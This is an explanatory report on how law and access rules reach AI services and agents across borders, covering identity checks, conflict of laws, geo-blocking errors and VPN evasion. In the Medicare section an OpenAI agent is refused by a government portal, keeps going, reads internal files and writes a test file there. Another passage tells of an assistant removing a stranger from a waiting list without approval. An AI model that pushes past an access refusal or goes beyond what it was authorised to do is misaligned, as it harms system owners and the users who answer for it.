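Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). It may ask for a government ID and a selfie after someone connects from an unsupported region or appears to be reselling access.

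A passport proves nationality, which isn't one of the three grounds for exclusion that Meduza lists. Those rules allow a Chinese student in Toronto with a personal account but exclude a Canadian in Shanghai. A passport check can show whether the account holder is a real person whose name matches the account. A residence permit or a lease would be better evidence of where she lives.

Some users say they lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport. One reported that Anthropic approved him on 31 October, reviewed him again on 12 November and then closed his account. Others kept their access after showing one. In October, Meduza reported similar complaints from users with Russian passports.

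These accounts don't establish that Anthropic excludes people by nationality. Some users with Chinese passports kept their access, which suggests that the passport alone isn't decisive, and some of those who lost access may have connected from China earlier. But Anthropic had published no figures for checks or closures by 12 November, so outsiders can't work out how often it closes the wrong account. Users also complained that support pages kept redirecting them, which would make a mistake harder to correct.

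### Unauthorised resale

An identity check shows who opened an account, but other people may be using it. In unauthorised resale, an eligible person or company obtains access and passes it on to people the developer would refuse. The account holder's passport, bank card and company registration may all be genuine.

Anthropic forbids unapproved resale, but resale can look like ordinary business. Like a reseller, the Warsaw translation company sends requests from thousands of people through one account. If Anthropic closed every account that seemed to have many users, it would lose many legitimate customers.

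Chinese companies allegedly kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services, VPNs and other workarounds, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules. The allegations don't show how common this is, but we would expect such workarounds when access is resold, since traffic from a cloud server looks much the same whoever owns the customer.

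From 20 November 2026, OpenAI will review outside services that give users direct access to its models, such as model routers, which send each request to one of several developers' models. EconoTimes reports that these services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This puts the work on companies that are closer to the user and have more evidence. The approach will succeed only if they use that evidence, even though turning users away costs them revenue.

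### Customer identification for cloud services

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of cloud infrastructure (rented computing power, storage and networks) to run written programmes for identifying their foreign customers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Their foreign resellers would have to do the same. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models, and the department could restrict access for particular foreign people or countries, according to the law firm Blank Rome.

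The proposal probably wouldn't cover a company that only sells access to a finished model. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the definition of a covered product, which must let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A customer who rents a server can do that, but one who sends prompts to Claude is using software that Anthropic has already defined. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post aimed at companies that pass on access to models, argues that the proposal covers more than conventional cloud services, though VOVE ID is a vendor with an interest in that reading.

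Some lawyers thought the proposal already went too far. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues called the proposal's demands "potentially burdensome" and pointed out that it would cover proxy services and content-delivery networks.

The proposal does not seem to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID, writing in 2026 or later, still refers to the final rule as forthcoming.

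Even if the department adopted the rule unchanged, it would identify cloud companies' customers, not the users of those customers' apps. AWS would have to establish that the translation company is Polish and who owns or controls it, but it wouldn't learn that the person with the leaflet is in Kherson.

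## Which law reaches an agent's action abroad

When the pharmacist in Kherson had her leaflet translated, only the companies in the chain handled her request. An agent also deals with businesses and websites outside that chain. It may order from a shop in one country and download pages from a website in another, and to both it appears to be visiting from wherever its computer is.

Those acts can fall under different laws, so somebody has to divide the task and work through it one act at a time.

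### Dividing the task into acts

The same steps work for each act:

1. Describe what the agent did to someone else. "Find me a pen" is a task, while ordering one from a shop is an act.
2. Identify the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acted. Note the company that runs the agent too, because an injured party may prefer to sue it.
3. Decide which kind of law is involved: contract, civil wrong, crime, or regulation such as tax. One act can involve several.
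4. Look up the connecting factor for that kind of law.
5. Find the place it points to, and the evidence for it.

It's worth classifying the act first and leaving the server's location for last, even though the location is easy to find. It hardly matters for a contract but can matter a great deal for a crime.

The list of acts should come from the agent's log, because agents do things their users never asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. The booking affected the user's contract with the gym. If the customer who was removed had been in another country, her complaint might have fallen under a different law from the booking.

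### A fountain pen from Osaka

Suppose a man in Leipzig asks an agent to find him a discontinued Japanese fountain pen at a fair price. The agent runs on a rented server in Virginia. To learn what such pens usually cost, it requests 40,000 pages in ten minutes from an archive of auction prices, whose owner and servers are in Lyon. The archive's website goes down for three hours. The agent then orders a pen from a shop in Osaka and has it sent to Leipzig.

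| Act | Kind of law | Decisive fact | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the pen | Contract | Where the man lives and whether the shop targets Germany; otherwise, where the shop is based | German law, or at least its mandatory protection, if the shop targets Germany. Otherwise Japanese law |
| Overloading the archive | Civil wrong | Where the damage occurred | French law |
| Overloading the archive | Crime, but only if somebody intended it | Where the archive, the server and the people responsible are | French law, and possibly American and German law too |
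| Having the pen sent to Leipzig | Tax | Where the goods enter the country | German import VAT |

The first row covers a purchase where the shop's terms specify no governing law, or specify Japan's. The first two rows cover cases heard by a German or French court, since an American court would use different rules.

### Why both websites see an American

The agent's IP address belongs to a cloud company, and a lookup will correctly place it in Virginia. Amazon publishes a list of its cloud addresses with the region for each.

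The shop's website chooses what to display based on the visitor's country, so it shows the agent prices in dollars, American delivery rates and the terms for customers in the United States. If the shop has a page about German customers' right to return goods, the agent may never see it.

The archive serves its English-language version and records an American visitor. After the crash, its staff trace the requests to the cloud company and assume that an American business was copying their data. If they block the company's whole range of addresses, they will also turn away everyone else whose agent runs there.

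Mistaking the man for an American doesn't change the archive's duties under the GDPR, because a company based in France owes them to American visitors too. The mistake can matter under the EU's geo-blocking rules, which generally forbid a trader to redirect a customer in another EU country to a different version of its website because of where he lives, unless he agrees. The archive may redirect German customers in this way without realising it.

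An agent that worked inside the man's own browser would use his home connection, so the visit would appear to both websites to come from Germany. His apparent country therefore depends on how the company designed its product. Some companies sign their agents' requests cryptographically, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT's agent. A signature lets a website confirm which company's agent is visiting, but not which country the principal is in.

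A website that recognises a data-centre IP address should treat the visitor's country as unknown. The shop gets much better evidence at checkout, when the agent enters an address in Leipzig and German bank card details. The archive's pages are free to read without an account, so the archive never gets better evidence than the IP address.

### The purchase

A German court would start with Rome I, the EU's regulation on contracts. If the parties haven't chosen a law, Article 4 supplies a default for each common type of contract. The law of the seller's country governs a sale of goods, and the law of the provider's country governs a contract for services. For a company, this usually means the country of its central administration. Under Article 4, Japanese law would therefore govern the sale of the pen, wherever the buyer's software ran.

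Auctions are an exception, because the law of the place where the auction happens governs the sale, "if such a place can be determined". If the agent had won the pen in an online auction, that place might be impossible to determine, and a court would probably apply the law of the seller's country instead. Article 4 also lets a court apply the law of a country that is manifestly more closely connected with the contract, but a rented server in Virginia is far too weak a connection to meet that test.

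But the man is a consumer, so Article 6 takes priority over Article 4 if the shop targets customers in Germany. He may never have seen the shop's German advertising, because the agent did the searching. The EU Court's 2013 judgment in *Emrek* suggests this doesn't matter. Lokman Emrek, who lived in Saarbrücken, had heard from acquaintances about a used-car dealer just across the French border. The Court held that he could rely on the consumer rules on jurisdiction without showing that the dealer's website had led him to the contract. Courts generally read the comparable condition in Rome I the same way.

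In a Japanese court, the Virginia address could matter more. Japan's statute on applicable law also lets consumers invoke the mandatory rules of the country where they live, unless the business didn't know where the consumer lived and had reasonable grounds for not knowing. The shop can't easily claim this after addressing a parcel to Leipzig. If the agent had instead bought a digital catalogue, paid through an intermediary and given no postal address, the shop could point to an American connection and argue that it had no reason to think the consumer lived in Germany.

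An American court might not apply the seller's law. Many state courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a 1971 summary of American law. If the parties haven't chosen a law, the Restatement favours the law of the place where the seller has to deliver the goods. If the shop promised delivery to Leipzig, that suggests German law, whereas Japanese law would govern the same sale under Article 4 of Rome I. If the shop's terms choose a law, an American court will usually apply it to a consumer as well, unless it offends a fundamental policy of a state with a much stronger interest in the dispute.

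Virginia's courts have traditionally followed an older rule and applied the law of the place where the parties made the contract, meaning where the last act needed to conclude it occurred. Under that rule, an agent that clicks "accept" on a server in Virginia might seem to make the contract there. But the state's statute on electronic transactions weighs against that reading, because it treats an electronic message as sent from the sender's place of business or, if the sender has none, from their home.

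### What the UN texts settle

Several rules in the United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, adopted in 2005, depend on a party's place of business. Under Article 6, a place isn't a party's place of business merely because the equipment that supports its computer system is there, or because other people can reach the system from there. A national domain name or email address also doesn't create a presumption that the party's place of business is in that country.

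If the principal were a pen dealer in Leipzig buying for stock, a server in Virginia would not make him a Virginian business under Article 6. A party is also presumed to be where it says it is, unless the other party proves otherwise. An agent can use this presumption by stating its principal's address.

The convention doesn't cover purchases for personal or household use, so it wouldn't help the man in the example. It also applies only where the law of a member state governs the contract. Singapore has joined, but Germany, Japan and the United States had not by 2025. Article 6 is more useful as a statement of a widely accepted idea than as a rule that courts in those countries would have to apply.

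In 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers contracts that software forms or performs without a person reviewing each step. Under the Model Law, a court cannot refuse to recognise such a contract merely because no human took part. The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

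Suppose the man set a limit of 50,000 yen, but the agent misread a price and paid 300,000. Under the model law, the order counts as his. An optional article would stop the shop from relying on the order if he could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it. The shop received an ordinary order at its listed price, so that article probably wouldn't help him. If German consumer law applies, he has a right to return the pen, which might help.

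The model law contains no rule for choosing between countries' laws, and it has no force until a legislature enacts it. If Japan had enacted it and Germany hadn't, a German judge would still need Rome I to decide whether to apply the Japanese version. Under Article 10 of Rome I, the law that would govern the contract also decides whether a contract exists. But a party can rely on the law of his home country to show that he never consented, if it would be unreasonable to hold him to the governing law.

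The phrase "the person who uses the system" is also ambiguous. The man gave the instruction, but another company may have built the agent, chosen the model and set the rules for when it has to ask for approval. In an ordinary purchase, the user is presumably the man, since he wanted the pen. Who the user is becomes less obvious when an employee sets up an agent and several departments give it instructions, or when one agent hires another.

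### The overloaded archive

Rome II is the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies to civil wrongs. Under its general rule, in Article 4(1), the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, regardless of where somebody caused the damage or where its indirect consequences follow. The archive's servers failed in Lyon, so French law applies despite the links to Leipzig and Virginia.

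The answer is less certain if the archive keeps its servers in Dublin, because the servers then failed in Ireland but the company lost its income in France. If the lost income is only an indirect consequence of the failure, Irish law governs the claim. The company could reply that its direct loss was the interruption of its business, which it runs from Lyon. Rome II doesn't define damage to a website, and many businesses don't know which data centre holds their data, so the governing law may depend on a server location that neither side had considered.

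Two other parts of Article 4 can displace the general rule. If the person claimed to be liable and the injured party both habitually live or have their head offices in the same country, that country's law applies. A German archive with servers in Lyon could therefore sue the man under German law. Under Article 4(3), another country's law applies if the case is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for example through an existing contract. If the archive had required an account and the agent had accepted terms limiting automated requests, the law governing those terms might also govern the claim for the crash.

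The law that Article 4 selects also determines who is liable. A judge can therefore choose the law before deciding whether to blame the man or the company that runs the agent, but must first check whether either shares a home country with the archive. Under French law, the archive could argue that the man or the company was negligent. French law also makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody. The archive might try to extend that rule to software, though it is far from clear who has custody of an agent running on a rented server.

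American courts could reach a different result. Under the *Restatement*, a judge weighs the place of injury against the place of the conduct that caused it, the parties' homes and the place where any relationship between them is centred. If the agent company's engineers in San Francisco decided not to limit the agent's requests, an American judge might regard California as important. Virginia's courts apply the law of the place of the wrong, so they would probably still choose French law. The server's location in Virginia matters little under either approach, because nobody there decided anything.

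### When several countries can prosecute

No equivalent of Rome II picks one law for a computer crime, so several countries may be entitled to prosecute the same act.

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, lists the main grounds for jurisdiction. Under Article 22, each member must be able to prosecute computer offences committed in its territory. According to the treaty's explanatory report, this includes an attack on a computer in the country by someone who is elsewhere. Unless they opt out, members must also be able to prosecute offences on ships that fly their flag and aircraft registered with them, and offences by their nationals abroad if the act is a crime where it happened or no country has territorial jurisdiction there. Article 22 also lets members add other grounds in their own laws.

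France's criminal code treats an offence committed over an electronic network as committed in France if the victim lives in France or is a company with its registered office there. If the archive's servers were in Dublin, French prosecutors could still act, even though Irish law might govern the claim for damages. The newer UN convention on cybercrime, opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, also lets states claim jurisdiction over offences against their nationals.

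The United States could claim jurisdiction because of the server. Its main computer-crime statute covers computers in the country and foreign computers used in a way that affects American commerce or communications. American courts have also accepted jurisdiction over attacks from abroad. In 2001, a federal court in Connecticut held that it could try Aleksey Ivanov, who had broken into a local company's computers from Russia, because the harm occurred in Connecticut. Germany could claim jurisdiction because the man gave his instruction in Leipzig.

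Germany, France, the United States and Japan all belong to the Budapest Convention. If several members claim jurisdiction over a case, Article 22 requires them to consult, where appropriate, about which should prosecute, but it doesn't rank their claims.

The Virginia server thus matters more in criminal law than in any other area of law in the example. But probably no crime was committed. Under the convention, interfering with a computer system means seriously hindering it, intentionally and without right. The man wanted to know the price of a pen, and nothing suggests that the agent company wanted the archive to crash. Careless requests don't meet that definition, though they may lead to a claim for damages.

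### The Australian Medicare portal

Australia had a real case of this kind in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. The portal holds aggregated figures rather than patient records, and researchers are their main users. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal had first refused the agent's request.

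OpenAI told the government that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept access. Officials told BOL News that on three other government websites the agent had only viewed public information, with authorisation. But Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, describes breaches of several sites.

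Australia learned of the incident almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
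| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for reports from the public. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials have been told |

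Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

Australia's territorial claim was straightforward because the computer belonged to its government. The Attorney-General's Department explains that the reach of each federal offence can be broad or narrow, depending on the offence's purpose, international law and comity. Parliament gave computer offences a broad reach, so they apply if a result of the conduct occurs in Australia, wherever the agent's server was. If all the conduct took place abroad and the accused is a foreign company, the attorney-general must consent to a prosecution.

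The difficulty is in proving the offence, which the Australian Parliament's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* summarises as knowingly and intentionally causing unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called it a relevant offence but didn't say whether anyone had committed it. An agent isn't a legal person, so it can't have intent or knowledge, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person had them. Hattie thought this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

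A prosecutor might get around this by using a provision in Australia's criminal code that lets a court attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Dana McKay of RMIT University told Information Age it was "a bit disingenuous" to describe the model as misaligned, since its makers train such models to overcome obstacles. But training a model to persist is not the same as intending it to enter a particular government's files, and no court has considered the argument in this case.

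### Which authorities acted

Several Australian bodies investigated or questioned OpenAI. Services Australia examined the portal with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. The government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review, which the prime minister's department carried out with other agencies. A parliamentary inquiry heard from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman reports that he apologised and described the breaches as accidental. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

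The police didn't open an investigation. They told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That article, compiled from other outlets' reports, also states that the agent broke no current law. The evidence doesn't establish this, because no prosecutor or judge has ruled on it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

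According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic also acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell a government about such an incident. Australian criminal law could in principle reach OpenAI, but the police never tested this, and by the companies' account they had no duty to report the incident.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

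The argument for keeping the existing conflict rules is that they depend on where people, companies and damage are, and all three still exist when software does the work. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the man in Leipzig is the buyer, the archive in Lyon is the victim, and Rome I and Rome II need no amendment. The UN texts take the same approach. The Medicare case also supports it, since nobody seriously disputed that Australia had a claim over what happened to an Australian government computer.

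Critics of that view can point to cases where the tool analogy works less well. One task may send an agent to forty websites in forty countries, and if it damages all of them, Rome II may require applying forty laws. A claimant may also be unable to discover whose agent it was, especially behind a reseller. These burdens are real, but networks of hijacked computers have caused both for decades. A new connecting factor would help with the first only by depriving some victims of their own country's law, and it wouldn't help claimants identify the defendant.

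In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". This would make choosing the law harder, because Rome I and Rome II depend on a party's habitual residence or central administration, and software that can move from Virginia to Frankfurt in seconds has neither. Legislators would have to assign it a home, most obviously that of the person or company behind it, which courts can already use.

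The European Parliament also drafted an AI liability regulation in 2020. It would have applied "on the territory of the Union" where an AI-driven activity had caused harm, bypassing Rome II for cases within its scope. The wording left it unclear whether the activity or the harm had to be in the Union. Both interpretations might cover the archive in the pen example, but they would give different answers if an agent in Frankfurt crashed a website in Osaka. The Commission never proposed that regulation. It proposed a narrower directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

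Australia is changing companies' duties rather than how courts choose between laws. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on criminal law, under which officials would consider a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply if a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor could then prove carelessness instead of intent, which would remove the obstacle Hattie described.

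The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose large penalties, and to legislate in 2027. Another recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of agents' cyber incidents and other misaligned behaviour. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough.

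Both proposals still need a connecting factor, and the recommendations that Bot Mutiny quotes don't contain one. Harm in Australia is the natural choice for the offence, but the choice is harder for the reporting duty. If an agent sold to Australians breaks into a French website, the Australian government might want to know, because the same model could do the same in Australia. But if every country with customers required reports of all incidents worldwide, a developer might have to file dozens of reports about a single event. Parliament could limit the duty to incidents that affect Australian systems, but the government would then learn less about dangerous models before they caused harm in Australia.

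The existing conflict-of-laws rules seem adequate for most of what agents do today. The bigger gaps are in proving fault, finding out whose agent acted, and making companies report what happened.

### What an agent can check before it acts

An agent can often learn which countries are involved by reading the website. French law requires website publishers to identify themselves and their hosting company in a legal notice, and Japanese law requires online shops to state their name and address. In the pen example, the agent would have learned from two short pages that it was dealing with companies in Lyon and Osaka.

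The archive's IP address might not have shown the agent where the archive's server was. Many websites use a content-delivery network, which answers visitors from the nearest of its own servers. An agent in Virginia may therefore connect to a server in Virginia while overloading one in Lyon. Looking up an IP address is no more reliable for the agent than it was for the shop.

Before ordering, the agent should choose Germany in the shop's country menu instead of accepting the American version of the page. It should then read the terms for German customers, look for a governing-law clause and save a copy of both. If the price exceeds the man's limit or the return policy is missing, it can ask him before buying. The company that runs the agent could also serve German customers from a data centre in Germany, which would make the shop more likely to show the right terms, though the governing law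 would probably be the same.

An agent can avoid most of the trouble at the archive without knowing the law. A website can publish instructions for automated visitors in a file called robots.txt, and an overloaded server can return a standard "too many requests" code, sometimes with a waiting time. An agent that follows these signals and limits its own speed is unlikely to crash anything. The signals aren't legal permission, since a website's terms may forbid what its robots.txt file allows.

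The Medicare portal had refused the agent's request, which is the clearest kind of warning. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in Australia, the United States and every other country that has implemented the Budapest Convention. An agent that stops when a website denies it access, and reports this to its principal, therefore doesn't need to work out which of those countries it is in.

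## Deciding under uncertainty: over-blocking, evasion and the alternatives

When a company decides whether to apply a regional rule, its evidence usually shows only that a user is probably in a particular place. The company seldom has as clear a basis for its decision as an agent has for stopping when a website refuses it.

The company can over-block, which means applying a place's restriction to people whom that place's law doesn't cover, or it can allow evasion, which means people escape a rule that does apply to them by appearing to be somewhere else. Evasion can be deliberate, as with a VPN, or accidental, because of a bad database entry. With the same evidence, the company can usually reduce one mistake only by making more of the other.

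### From an error rate to a number of people

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, all in the United States. One state prohibits it, and 4% of the users are there, which is about Illinois's share of the population. The company blocks everyone whom its database places in that state. To work out who gets blocked, we need some assumptions:

- the law depends on where the user is, and the company has only an IP lookup to go on;
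- the lookup gives the right state for 80% of users, both inside and outside the restricted state, in line with MaxMind's estimate for American addresses;
- the lookup always returns some American state;
- when it misplaces someone from another state, it picks the restricted state 4% of the time, in proportion to that state's share of users;
- nobody uses a VPN.

Of the 40,000 users in the state, the company blocks 32,000 and misses 8,000. The lookup also gives the wrong location for 192,000 of the 960,000 users elsewhere, and it places 4% of those, or 7,680 people, in the restricted state. In total, the company blocks 39,680 people, about a fifth of whom are outside the state.

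That fifth barely changes with the size of the state. If 1% of users were in the state, the company would correctly block 8,000 people and wrongly block 1,980.

Now suppose 10% of the state's users use a VPN that exits in another state, and nobody outside uses one that exits in the restricted state. The company misses all 4,000 VPN users and a fifth of the other 36,000. It wrongly blocks the same number of people as before.

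National rules can rely on much better location data. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users worldwide, 1% of them in a country with a restriction. Nobody uses a VPN, and the location lookup identifies the right country for 99.8% of people everywhere. The lookup then misplaces 1,980 of the 990,000 people outside the restricted country. If those errors are spread across countries in proportion to their users, about 20 people are wrongly placed in the restricted country. In the worst case, all 1,980 are.

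| Case | Rightly blocked | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocked people who are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with 4% of users, 80% accuracy | 32,000 | 8,000 | 7,680 | 19% |
| Same state, 10% of its users on a VPN | 28,800 | 11,200 | 7,680 | 21% |
| Country with 1% of users, 99.8% accuracy, errors in proportion | 9,980 | 20 | About 20 | 0.2% |
| Same country, all misplaced outsiders land there | 9,980 | 20 | 1,980 | 17% |

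The assumption about where misplaced users are assigned matters most and is also the least realistic. Where they are assigned depends on the carriers' gateways and the vendors' defaults. If the restricted state hosts a gateway for its neighbours and receives 12% of the misplaced users instead of 4%, the company wrongly blocks 23,040 people, or 42% of everyone it blocks. A system that assumes a user is in the United States whenever it has no location for them would come close to the worst case for a country.

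Blocking every VPN address would block the 4,000 VPN users in the state. But if 10% of users elsewhere also use VPNs, the company would turn away those 96,000 users too.

### Bluesky's block of Mississippi

Bluesky, a social network with a small staff, blocked all users in Mississippi on 22 August 2025. The state's House Bill 1126 requires social platforms to check the age of everyone who opens an account and to get a parent's consent for minors. The Supreme Court had just refused to suspend the law while a lawsuit against it continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

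In *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025), Bluesky said that anyone with a Mississippi IP address would see a message instead of the app until the courts had ruled. It explained that it couldn't spare the staff to build the age checks, faced penalties of up to $10,000 per user, and objected to having to track which users were children.

The block immediately affected people outside Mississippi because, according to Dataconomy's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi over HB 1126 law* (2025), their mobile carriers were sending traffic through servers in the state. The next day, Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, said the company was working on an update to its location detection that he hoped would fix some of the inaccuracies.

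The update probably had the app request the phone's GPS location. A copy of Bluesky's app code that other developers have adapted contains a dialog headed "Confirm your location" that asks for GPS access. The code's error messages refer to a screen for blocked users, so the dialog seems to have let them show that they were somewhere else.

Carrier routing may also have let some people past the block. Nic Nichols, a Mississippi user interviewed for Mississippi Free Press' *Bluesky is back for Mississippi adults*, could still open the app on mobile data but not on Wi-Fi, presumably because her carrier's traffic joined the internet in another state. Four of the six users interviewed had used a VPN. Others reached the network through different apps, which Bluesky's block didn't cover, so they didn't need to disguise their location.

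On 8 December, without waiting for the courts, Bluesky readmitted adults in Mississippi who proved their age with a payment card, photo ID or part of their social security number. It kept minors out because it still refused to build the parental-consent system. Readmitting adults made location errors less harmful, because an adult in Tennessee whom Bluesky wrongly placed in Mississippi would now face an age check instead of losing the service.

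Bluesky chose differently where the law demanded less. In Britain, it was already checking ages only for certain content and features. In September 2025, it announced age checks for South Dakota and Wyoming while continuing to block Mississippi (EFF, 2025). Other small platforms also differed in how they responded to Mississippi. Dreamwidth, an online journal service, planned to block all Mississippi addresses from 1 September, while Nextdoor stopped only under-18s in the state from opening accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification*.

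### AI services that withdrew

Some AI companies have also left a jurisdiction rather than comply with its rules. After Illinois's therapy act took effect, the company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked people in the state and showed them a message urging them to contact their legislators. Earkick, a competitor, stayed but stopped describing its chatbot as therapy. Because the act covers both what a company offers and what it advertises, the new description might help Earkick in a way that no location check could, but not if the chatbot still provides therapy.

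OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the Italian data-protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose at the same time. The recovery suggests that many people who depended on ChatGPT soon regained access or found a substitute.

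### How many people get round a block

The best measurement comes from American pornography sites. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) examines what people did when Pornhub blocked access in states that had passed age-check laws. It uses browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 internet users who had installed tracking software, and compares devices in newly blocked states with devices in states that Pornhub hadn't blocked. The panel company assigned each device to a home area without relying on its current IP address, so turning on a VPN didn't move it to another state.

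In the second month after a block, people spent 54% less time on Pornhub. Brown and colleagues attribute the remaining 46% mainly to VPNs. They couldn't observe VPN use directly, and people may have spent some of that time on the page announcing the block. But visits to that page should have declined as people learned about the law, and the remaining time stayed roughly stable.

They also followed what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest sites:

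| Hours | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 50 | Were on sites that ignored the law, and stayed there |
| About 30 | Continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs |
| About 10 | Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law |
| About 10 | Ended |

These figures describe adults, although the laws are meant to protect children. The software also missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on phones. The 46% is a share of hours rather than users, so if the heaviest users were the most likely to get a VPN, less than 46% of users evaded the block.

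Even so, 10% looks like a low estimate of VPN use when people badly want what they have lost. If half of the state's 40,000 users in the earlier example had VPNs, the company would correctly block only 16,000 people in the state, and nearly a third of all the people it blocked would be in other states.

Searches changed in the same direction. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2025) compared Google searches in states that had passed such laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. After three months, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, searches for a large site that didn't were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. Searching for a VPN shows interest but doesn't show that the person used one. Google also locates searches by IP address, so people already using a VPN may be counted in another state.

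In Britain, pornography sites and some other services had to introduce strong age checks by 25 July 2025. Daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before that date to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November, according to Ofcom figures in The Independent (2025). Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* confirms that the figures are based on data from Apptopia, an analytics company. They are modelled estimates, and an Ofcom spokesperson told ISPreview that Apptopia combines several data sources. The figures can't show how many of the new users wanted to avoid an age check.

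Ofcom's estimate for VPN apps in general roughly doubled. It is a better guide to how many people were using them than VPN sellers' figures, which sound much larger. Proton VPN announced that British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400% as the checks began, but a seller that usually gets 100 sign-ups an hour would reach that figure with 1,500, and the percentage doesn't show how many customers stayed.

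Children in Britain mostly evade age checks without hiding their location. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) found that 10% of 11- to 17-year-olds surveyed said they had got round a check by changing where they appeared to be, while 24% said they had pretended to be someone else, most often by giving a false date of birth. Better location data would not detect a false date of birth. The true figures may be higher, because the children reported their own behaviour, in most cases after a parent had passed them the survey.

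### Alternatives to a block

A company that doubts where a user is can do several things besides blocking or ignoring the rule.

| Response | Who bears a location error | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Block | People elsewhere who lose the service | Compliance is very expensive and blocked users have good substitutes |
| Apply the strictest rule everywhere | Nobody, but people elsewhere live under a rule their own law doesn't impose | Cheap duties, such as disclosing that a chatbot is an AI |
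| Apply the rule above a confidence threshold | People whose evidence points the wrong way | The law tolerates some error, and the strength of the evidence varies |
| Ask the user | The user, who has to answer, and the people the rule protects if she lies | Rules that benefit her, and actions that can wait |
| Answer conditionally | A reader who follows the wrong branch | Information she can check before acting |
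| Hand over to a person | The user, who has to wait | Irreversible actions and disputed blocks |

A block may send people to services that take less care. Some Mississippi users went back to X, which hadn't announced any age checks. About ten of every 100 hours of pornography viewing moved to sites that ignored the law. A company can fairly reply that it is responsible only for its own service, and that another ten of those 100 hours stopped altogether. For an agent, the timing of a block matters too. If the agent refuses to book a trip from the start, the user can book it herself, but if it stops after buying the flight, she may have a ticket and nowhere to stay.

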